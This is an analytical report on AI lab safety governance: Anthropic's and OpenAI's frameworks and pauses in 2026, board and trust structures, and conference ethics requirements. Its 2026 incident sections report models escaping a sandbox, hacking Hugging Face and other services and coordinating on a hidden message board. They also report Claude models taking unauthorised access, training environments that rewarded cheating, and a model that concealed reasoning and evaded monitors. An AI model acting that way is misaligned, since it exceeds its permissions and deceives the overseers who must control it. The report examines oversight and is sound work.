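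Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Version 3.0 set a demanding standard for "highly capable", requiring that a model be able to compress two years of AI progress into one. An April 2026 amendment allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic alongside its board, to request a review and approve the reviewers.

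Williams and Freund worry that without its promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny, and keeping it would have been a credible warning to governments. Admitting to high risk in a report that justifies a release is unlikely to have the same effect. They describe the new system as Anthropic "grading its own homework", and fear that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken them without adding the reports.

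They nevertheless came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. They had always thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and they think it is better for the company to say so than to leave a promise in place and later invoke its escape clause. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

Honesty is a good reason for a company to withdraw a promise it expects to break, but Anthropic could have made a smaller promise in its place. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals, or requiring board approval to release any model above a certain capability. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. If it could accept that delay, it could probably have committed to something similar in writing.

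### OpenAI's summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, during an internal hacking test and hacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that they also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI staff later said that the company's agents had been working together for months before the hack, leaving notes for each other on a message board that employees did not know about. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, thought the models were trying to get a high score on the test rather than pursuing a longer-term plan.

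OpenAI's first response was to stop running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn rewards) on its latest models intended for release.

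Meanwhile OpenAI was testing Astra, which had played no part in the hack. On the night of 6 August it concluded that the model might be Critical for cybersecurity, and the next day it announced the pause in insufficiently secure work on Astra. The company also began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Further tests of Astra confirmed the Critical rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. On 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI released Astra with limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

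Experts told Forlini that the computing power OpenAI used just to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause delayed Astra's release by some weeks. The new monitoring adds a continuing overhead of roughly 20%.

### What the incident caused and what the framework required

OpenAI has explained its safety measures in different ways. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. The best way to separate the causes is to look at which models each measure covered, because the framework's strictest requirements applied only to Astra.

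| Measure | What it covered | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stop running models that could execute code or reach the internet | Research clusters | The incident |
| Halt reinforcement learning for two weeks | Latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | The incident |
| Monitor all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools | Models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | The incident |
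| Pause work that fell short of stricter security | Astra | The framework |
| Monitor every other use with tools | Astra | The framework |
| Hold the largest run until 28 August | Future versions of Astra | Both |
| Strengthen safeguards and limit access at release | Astra | The framework |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model in the table, had only reached High, the threshold below Critical. OpenAI extended its monitoring to Sol and similar models even though they lacked the Critical rating that made the Astra measures necessary. The hack therefore explains the broad measures better than the rating does, and OpenAI would probably have taken many of them even if Astra had turned out to be harmless.

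The framework would probably have led to the Astra measures even without the hack, since the rating came from Astra's own test results. It is less certain that OpenAI would have acted as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level if its models had not just broken into someone else's computers, which gave it good reason to be cautious about a borderline result. Government pressure seems a weaker explanation, since a White House official said that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

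The incident also exposed a gap in the framework. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, so the requirement for Critical safeguards during development had not applied to the models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. The models got out because the research environment had weaker protection. Before July the company had closely monitored the work it considered most dangerous, but not every training run or test in which models used tools.

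One of the new procedures sets a clear rule for when to stop, and it is stricter than anything in the framework. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Releasing Astra required a much larger judgement, which OpenAI made alone. The company had good evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, Sol. In tests designed to tempt models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a task, Sol attempted it 56% of the time and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. But OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor, and monitoring was one of the safeguards on which the release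 depended. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers told it to sabotage certain tasks, it could sometimes evade internal monitors. OpenAI may have been right that the risk was low enough, but its framework did not give anyone outside the company a say.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the pause as a positive sign. According to Axios, she thinks pacing should mean giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. OpenAI also announced it would revise the framework, most of which dates from 2023. An evaluator should check whether the new version would have required the two-week halt, and whether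 it keeps the Critical threshold that Astra crossed.

### Anthropic's less visible pauses

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it too had paused some work, after saying in mid-August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) presents both statements. They do not exactly contradict each other, because Anthropic's earlier argument was about the growing abilities of its models, whereas the pauses followed specific incidents. Still, the two companies behaved more alike that summer than it seemed at the time, which makes the episode weaker evidence that their leaders' values set them apart.

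The incidents became known in late July and early August. In three cases Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during a security test because an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which it had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August.

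A few months earlier, Anthropic had slowed some work without a public incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company had added reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which models practise, faster than staff could vet them. Some of them rewarded cheating. In April the company froze all changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work.

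This is fairly good evidence that a company's leaders can put safety ahead of products without bad press prompting them to. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the effort, though. Models that learn to cheat are less useful, and the weights of its best model are its most valuable property, which a thief could steal. One weakness of the effort was that staff had concentrated on the company's own systems and done much less about tests run by outside partners, where the July incidents happened.

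Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the two companies' pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Neither company's summer pause met that standard, because outsiders learned of most of the measures only afterwards.

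### What a six-week delay costs and what it buys

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. He also wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the decision.

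If this is accurate, it is the clearest case of leaders making a costly decision on their own judgement. Anthropic had already dropped its earlier promise to pause, and Amodei presented the delay as a new and higher standard rather than as something the policy required. An April 2026 amendment confirms only that the company may pause whenever it thinks it should.

The summer may still have had an influence, even though there was no immediate incident. Amodei came to favour slowing down in the same months that models from several companies broke out of their tests. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

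Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, the company may have given up a large part of any lead it had. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much time the delay would give everyone else and estimated that it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) describes the modelling in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and cautions that it probably underestimates the effect slightly.

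These estimates are compatible because a delay can set a company back weeks relative to its competitors while slowing the technology's overall progress by only days. Anthropic continued its research during the delay, so it can keep improving its methods and use them when pretraining begins. Its competitors also keep advancing the technology in the meantime.

Neither estimate measures how much safer the next model will be. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect weights that a hostile state would otherwise have stolen, the delay could be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. If it starts later with the same defences, it will have achieved little beyond delaying those capabilities by two or three days.

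Anthropic made another commitment that Lifland's group expects to matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. The group estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid automation would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The rule would work repeatedly, whereas the six-week delay happens once. However, Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and has not promised to continue it. The critic Olle Häggström writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that the offer is so inadequate it nearly left him speechless.

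A reader of StanislavKrym's post raised a more basic question, whether the delay set Anthropic back much at all. The company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend the time and computing power on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't settle this from the essay, but Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who according to Johnson include staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, could compare the original schedule with the new one and publish how much computing power had stood idle or moved to safety work.

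### Rules, discretion and shocks

OpenAI's framework had its clearest effect when a specific model met a specific condition. The company announced its doubts about Astra within a day and immediately restricted work on it. Without a written threshold, it could have kept the test results private and called the extra security routine. But the framework did not determine how long the restrictions lasted or whether the safeguards were good enough. Companies can also change their commitments, as Anthropic did when it expected keeping its promise to become very burdensome. A framework that a company can amend by itself binds it only while complying is less burdensome than the criticism an amendment would bring.

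Shocks produced faster and broader action. The Hugging Face hack led OpenAI to stop work that no threshold covered, and its disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents of its own. But the companies resumed most of the work within weeks and concentrated on the kinds of failure they had just seen. Relying on shocks also means waiting for something to go wrong, and the next failure may do more damage than the Hugging Face hack did.

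Leaders' discretion filled some of the gaps. Anthropic's freeze in April and its delay in November both went beyond what its written policy visibly required. Anyone who wants to influence such decisions has to persuade a few executives, and may have to do it again when the executives or the market change. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Two months later it was setting its own rules because no others specified when it should stop.

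People who want a framework to bind more tightly could therefore focus on reducing the company's control over it. An outside body could decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Amendments that weaken a requirement could apply only to models whose training had not yet begun, so a company could not relax a rule for a model it was about to launch. Companies could also publish what has to improve before a pause ends. With such criteria for the November delay, outsiders could check whether Anthropic restarted because it had met its standard or because the six weeks were over.

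## Boards, charters and ownership

A company's executives can rewrite its safety framework, but its board of directors can replace them. Most boards have little reason to do this over safety. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, shareholders elect directors, can remove and sue them, and often pay them in shares, all of which pushes directors to put profit first. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to change this by giving some of the shareholders' usual power to bodies meant to serve the public.

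### What a board can do

A board hires and dismisses the chief executive, and can demand information that managers would rather withhold, such as the result of a failed safety test. The company's charter, its founding legal document, can give directors a duty other than profit. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on how such a duty might have mattered when Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that its directors had a duty to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to prevent that situation.

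A duty to balance profit against other interests leaves directors free to choose profit, and a right to dismiss the chief executive may be unusable in practice. To judge a board's real power, it helps to ask who can replace the directors, who controls the money and the computers, and what staff would lose if the board acted. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before approving a launch, the board should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay and find out whether it would cause a financial crisis. If it would, the board has little practical power to order a delay.

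### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On paper, OpenAI's board in 2023 was about as independent as a board can be. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's directors still controlled the whole organisation, and investors could not vote them out.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman by four votes to none. According to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) coverage of a later trial over OpenAI's mission, the directors relied partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and one of the four. In it Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI. The board told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to Courthouse News, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he could not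 get clear answers from the directors either.

Microsoft offered to hire Altman, and then everyone else at OpenAI. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he had feared the turmoil would destroy the company. The board brought Altman back five days after dismissing him, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

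Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but Lopatto and Field (2026) report testimony that it could veto some of OpenAI's transactions. It had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its supercomputers and held a licence to sell its technology, so employees who moved to Microsoft could expect to continue much the same work. Microsoft also influenced who would oversee Altman next. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* describes Nadella's testimony that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, though he called these suggestions.

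Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their equity in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they would probably have lost the chance if the company had collapsed. Money, loyalty to Altman and anger at a board that would not explain itself all gave them reason to want him back, so it is hard to tell how much the money mattered.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make 700 people work for his replacement. Standing firm would not have stopped the research either, because if the staff had left, they would have continued building powerful models at Microsoft, without a nonprofit overseeing them. Even a director who cared only about safety therefore had a reason to give in. The board, which went through two interim chief executives in three days, might have done better with an explanation it could publish, a successor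 whom staff would accept and some understanding with Microsoft beforehand.

The dispute was about whether the directors could trust Altman, not about a particular model, so staff might react very differently to a board that delayed one launch and showed them the test results.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI later planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its for-profit business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, reviewed the restructuring. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan during the review, and in October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls. The attorneys general probably deserve much of the credit, although former employees,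 campaigners and Musk, who sued, had also opposed the original plan.

The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI accepted in return for the state's promise not to object. The table lists the terms that matter most for safety and their limits.

| What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|
| Only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them | Most of the same people sit on both boards |
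| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security" |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even one that the risk thresholds would allow | The committee consists of part-time directors |
| The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission or hand over control | A right to notice is not a veto |

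The duty on safety is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, because directors are not allowed to consider profit at all. But the nonprofit would lose money if a delay hurt the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control, values the nonprofit's stake in the company at nearly $200 billion.

The committee's power to halt a release is more practical than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because staff can accept a late model much more easily than the loss of their leader. The committee seems to have used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said he had met no pushback. His testimony is the best public evidence that a board structure has changed safety practice at a frontier developer,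 although he did not give enough detail to show how long the delays lasted or whether managers would have waited anyway.

The public learned of these delays only because Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found he had sued too late and that the judge dismissed his claims. The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had kept to its mission.

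Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. In late June, staff had linked suspicious activity to a security test but decided they did not need to stop it. The coalition Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about this. There was no release to halt, so the committee could have helped only if it had known what was happening inside the company. The coalition also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The memorandum requires the company to provide such help for free if the nonprofit reasonably needs it.

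### Paul Christiano's appointment

The memorandum also gave OpenAI a year to find a second director, besides Kolter, who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The foundation also put him on the Safety and Security Committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He remains an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

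Christiano is an uncomfortable choice for OpenAI. He has warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control in the near future, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level (Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026)).

The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* is less favourable. Its anonymous graders conclude that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", because nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. They suspect that the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face hack. The criticism of the board's overlap is fair, but the graders are guessing at the motive, and a director can be useful whatever the reason for choosing him. The memorandum's deadline explains why OpenAI had to appoint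 somebody that autumn, but not why it chose such an outspoken critic. The hack may well have influenced that choice.

Christiano and Kolter cannot outvote the other nine directors. Their influence depends mostly on the committee and on whether managers tell them about a problem early enough to act.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic kept its shareholders but gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to choose most of its directors. The Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five, including Christiano, and trustees now elect their own successors for one-year terms. The Trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic value but lets it elect and remove directors, and the number of directors it controls this way grew over time. It also advises the board and management.

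When the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found in October that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. A vacancy is easy to fill, but while it lasted, the Trust's directors could not have outvoted Amodei and the shareholders' directors.

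Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public keeps the Trust's right to elect a majority of the board, but it also strengthens the founders. According to the filing for the sale, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders will receive a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the Trust. They would have a formal way to do so, whereas OpenAI's chief executive and staff overruled their board in 2023 by threatening to leave.

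The founders may use their votes to protect safety from impatient investors, which is presumably part of the reason they have them. But the arrangement then depends on the founders' values, and the Trust adds protection mainly if they leave or disagree with each other. Outside shareholders would struggle to enforce the Trust's terms. Sharma notes that to sue, they would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Few investors could afford that in a company of Anthropic's size.

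The Trust also has a direct role in some safety decisions. It can request an outside review, and both it and the board must approve any risk report that relies heavily on the risks competitors already pose. There is no public case of the Trust refusing such approval or changing any other safety decision. Its appointments are visible, but Mowshowitz considers it a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Narasimhan has brought more than 35 medicines through regulation, which is relevant to releasing a dangerous product carefully but would not help him judge whether a model was hiding its abilities.

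### A council without power and a promise without an enforcer

Google's attempt at outside oversight was much weaker, and it lasted nine days. On 26 March 2019 the company announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to discuss difficult questions about its AI work, such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

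The council would probably have changed little if it had survived. Google chose its members, planned only four meetings that year and gave it no power to stop a product. Staff brought down both the council and the OpenAI board, but the council had even less protection because no charter or contract required Google to keep it.

OpenAI's best-known promise of resources for safety had a similar weakness. In July 2023 the company promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to "superalignment" research by Sutskever and Jan Leike's team. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. That month, Fortune reported that the company's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more computing power. Fortune's sources said the team never received close to 20%.

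The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. OpenAI had not said how much the team would receive each year. An even split would have meant 5% of the 2023 total each year, a shrinking share of the company's computing power as it bought more chips. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the work, so the computing power they used might count too. Only OpenAI's internal records could show whether it broke the promise. Still, if Fortune's sources are right, the team was losing the competition for chips long before the four years were up, and it could appeal to nobody outside management. A firmer promise would have set an amount for each quarter and given a board committee the right to see the records.

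### Whether boards work unseen

Supporters can argue that these structures work mostly out of public view. An executive who expects the board to block a risky launch may never propose it, and a trustee can change a plan with a private phone call. Kolter's testimony makes this more believable, because OpenAI's two formal delays might still be secret if Musk had not sued. The lack of a public case at Anthropic is therefore only weak evidence that its Trust has done nothing.

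But a board that never influences anything would look the same from outside, and the lack of known cases becomes harder to dismiss as difficult decisions accumulate. Since announcing the Trust in 2023, Anthropic has relaxed a security standard, dropped its promise to pause and released many frontier models. If the trustees had forced a change in any of these decisions, the company would have had some reason to publicise it as proof that the Trust works, although it might have worried about alarming investors. Kolter's account of meeting no resistance is also ambiguous. Managers may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for delays they could easily accept. The only board known to have acted against a frontier developer's chief executive on something he strongly opposed is OpenAI's, which lost its dispute with him in 2023.

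Both companies could provide better evidence without revealing secrets by publishing each year how many releases the committee or the Trust had delayed, for how long, and how often management had objected. OpenAI already has to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission, and California's attorney general could press it to include those figures.

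## Conference requirements and publication norms

A conference can set a rule for every researcher who wants to present there, while a board can restrain only its own company. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and a paper at one of the largest (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) can help someone finish a doctorate or get a job or promotion. NeurIPS usually rejects about three-quarters of submissions, so few authors would hurt their chances by ignoring a requirement that takes little effort to meet.

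The rules also apply to company researchers who submit papers. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) found in *AI Ethics Statements* that 39% of the 1,898 papers at NeurIPS 2020 had at least one author from industry, and over 16% had one from Google, DeepMind or another part of Alphabet. But the rules don't cover work that nobody submits, such as a training method that a company keeps secret or a new model that it describes only on its own website.

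### The impact statements of 2020

In early 2020 NeurIPS announced that every paper must include a statement of its broader impact, meaning its possible good and bad effects on society. A year later it replaced this requirement with a checklist on which authors had to say, among many other things, whether they had discussed any potential negative impacts. The two years form a natural experiment because the organisers changed the rule for everyone at once. That left no comparison group, but a sudden change in what authors wrote would probably be due to the rule.

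Most authors complied in 2020, though their statements were generally short, averaging 169 words. Ashurst and colleagues classed only 10% of the statements as opting out, some of them with just the words "Not applicable". NeurIPS had allowed this for very theoretical work, yet authors still attempted a statement in 75% of theory papers. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

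Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and a fifth of statements had no synonym of "negative". Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is crude, but Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and noticed a similar pattern. Some authors declared that their work had no negative effects, and others described its benefits at length and added a short caveat at the end. The most common type of impact was efficiency, which most researchers would have advertised even if statements weren't required. It came up in 30% of statements, ahead of bias (24%) and privacy (19%).

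Authors probably had little reason to work harder on their broader impact statements, since NeurIPS had told them it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Over 75% of the submitters believed that the conference did not take the statements into account at all. Just under half of the authors surveyed had spent less than an hour on theirs.

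Most authors stopped writing impact statements when the requirement ended. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 32.9% of them, down from roughly 90% that had attempted one the year before. The two figures come from studies that counted differently, and in 2021 any discussion also counted toward the page limit. Even so, such a large drop in one year suggests that most authors had written a statement only because they had to.

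The authors who continued to write statements rarely acted on the harms they described. Liu and colleagues read 231 of the 2021 statements and found that 11% proposed a way to reduce a harm, but only five (2.2%) described one that the authors had carried out. One of the five described a faster algorithm that reduced the environmental impact of training large models, which its authors had good reason to present regardless of that benefit. Other authors left the problem to the people who would use their method, to future researchers or to their subfield.

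### Papers flagged and papers rejected

NeurIPS also introduced an ethics review in 2020. Reviewers can flag a paper for ethical problems, and specialists in areas such as privacy or discrimination then read it and advise. In the first year only flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to the specialists, but from 2021 all flagged papers did.

The table's figures come from *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) and from the conference's own reviews of the process: *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) and NeurIPS (2023). The last two give slightly different counts of flagged papers for 2022. The *Reflections* count is 500.

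| Year | Submissions | Flagged for ethics | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 9,000 | 13 sent to specialists | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | Ethics chairs advised rejection or conditions for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | Not published |

Rejection on ethical grounds is therefore very rare. The organisers intended this, since they wanted the review to educate authors rather than police them. Similarly, NAACL, a conference on language processing, accepted seven papers subject to ethical conditions in 2021 and eventually rejected one of them (NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021)).

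A bigger weakness is that chance largely determines which papers the specialists see. In 2021 NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. Committees flagging at random would have agreed on fewer than one on average.

Reviewers also flag papers that have no apparent ethical issue. Luccioni and colleagues found 103 such papers among the 419 flagged in the main track in 2022. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, which apply to many language-processing papers, now require reviewers to justify each flag, and they warn that too many flags burden the process.

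### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS has kept the checklist and the advisory review. It rejects papers without a checklist before review, but it does not require a separate section on broader impacts, and authors can state that they have not discussed any harms. For example, *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical methods, answers "No" to the question about impacts and explains that it briefly mentions a benefit but does not address any negative impacts.

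The conference's code of ethics is stricter as written. Under the 2026 handbook, NeurIPS (2026) does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. If authors violate the code, it can withdraw their published paper or inform their employers. In practice, the ordinary reviewers and chairs still make the decision on each paper, and NeurIPS (2026) told prospective ethics reviewers that it may reject papers for gross violations only "in rare situations".

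ICML began requiring impact statements in 2024, but its template included a ready-made sentence for authors who saw no consequences worth highlighting. Authors could therefore meet the requirement without thinking about their work's consequences.

### Whether the research itself changed

The studies of impact statements could not show whether writing them changed anyone's research. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it was too early to tell, and noted that most authors had probably written their statements near the end of a project. By then they had chosen the problem, collected the data and run the experiments.

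The public ethics reviews record a few specific changes to papers. In one case, the authors agreed to replace an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn. Liu and colleagues read 96 reviews of 50 papers and found that authors replied to 56 of the reviews, always accepting at least some of the advice. But two-thirds of the reviews recommended adding material to the paper, and only 6% recommended removing anything. The sample also overrepresents cooperative authors, because the reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private.

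The most direct test comes from ICLR, which publishes its reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) identified 446 papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds, that were rejected or withdrawn, and that later appeared in a new version. It compared the parts the reviewers had objected to across the two versions. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing relevant, and in another 153 they had mainly changed the wording. In the remaining 76 (17%) they had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying details from data, adding safety tests or obtaining consent.

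Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. The next conference would assign new reviewers, who might not notice the problem.

The 17% figure could understate or overstate the flags' effect. Nishi and colleagues point out that they could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. They also did not follow accepted papers, where a conference can insist on changes before publication. If some flags were mistaken, as at NeurIPS, leaving the research unchanged was sometimes the right response. The figure could also be too high, because the study did not compare flagged papers with unflagged ones, and researchers who added a safety test might have planned to do so anyway. The study shows that some research changed after a flag, but not how often the flag caused the change.

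Nishi and colleagues want authors who resubmit a paper to confidentially disclose flags from earlier submissions, so that those flags aren't lost after a rejection. They also suggest an ethics review before the full paper, while authors can still change the design. Stanford's review of grant proposals works on the same principle.

NeurIPS may have had more influence outside its own review process. According to Luccioni and colleagues, Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up internal ethics reviews and gave the conference as one reason. If so, NeurIPS changed institutions that review projects much earlier than a conference can. But this is the organisers' account of their own programme, and they did not report what the internal reviews changed.

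### Why sharing code was easier to change

NeurIPS had clearer success in getting researchers to share their code. A machine learning result is reproducible if other people can obtain it again from the same data and code, which is difficult when the code is private. In 2019 NeurIPS announced that it expected, but did not require, accepted papers on new algorithms to come with code. It also introduced a checklist about methods and invited outsiders to try to reproduce the results. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) reports that the share of papers with code in their final version rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019.

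The policy probably does not explain the whole increase in code sharing. ICML, which strongly encouraged authors to share code, had already reached 67% earlier in 2019. Both conferences were promoting the practice, so comparing them does not isolate the policy's effect, but researchers across the field were clearly moving towards sharing code. Pineau and colleagues also say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of research.

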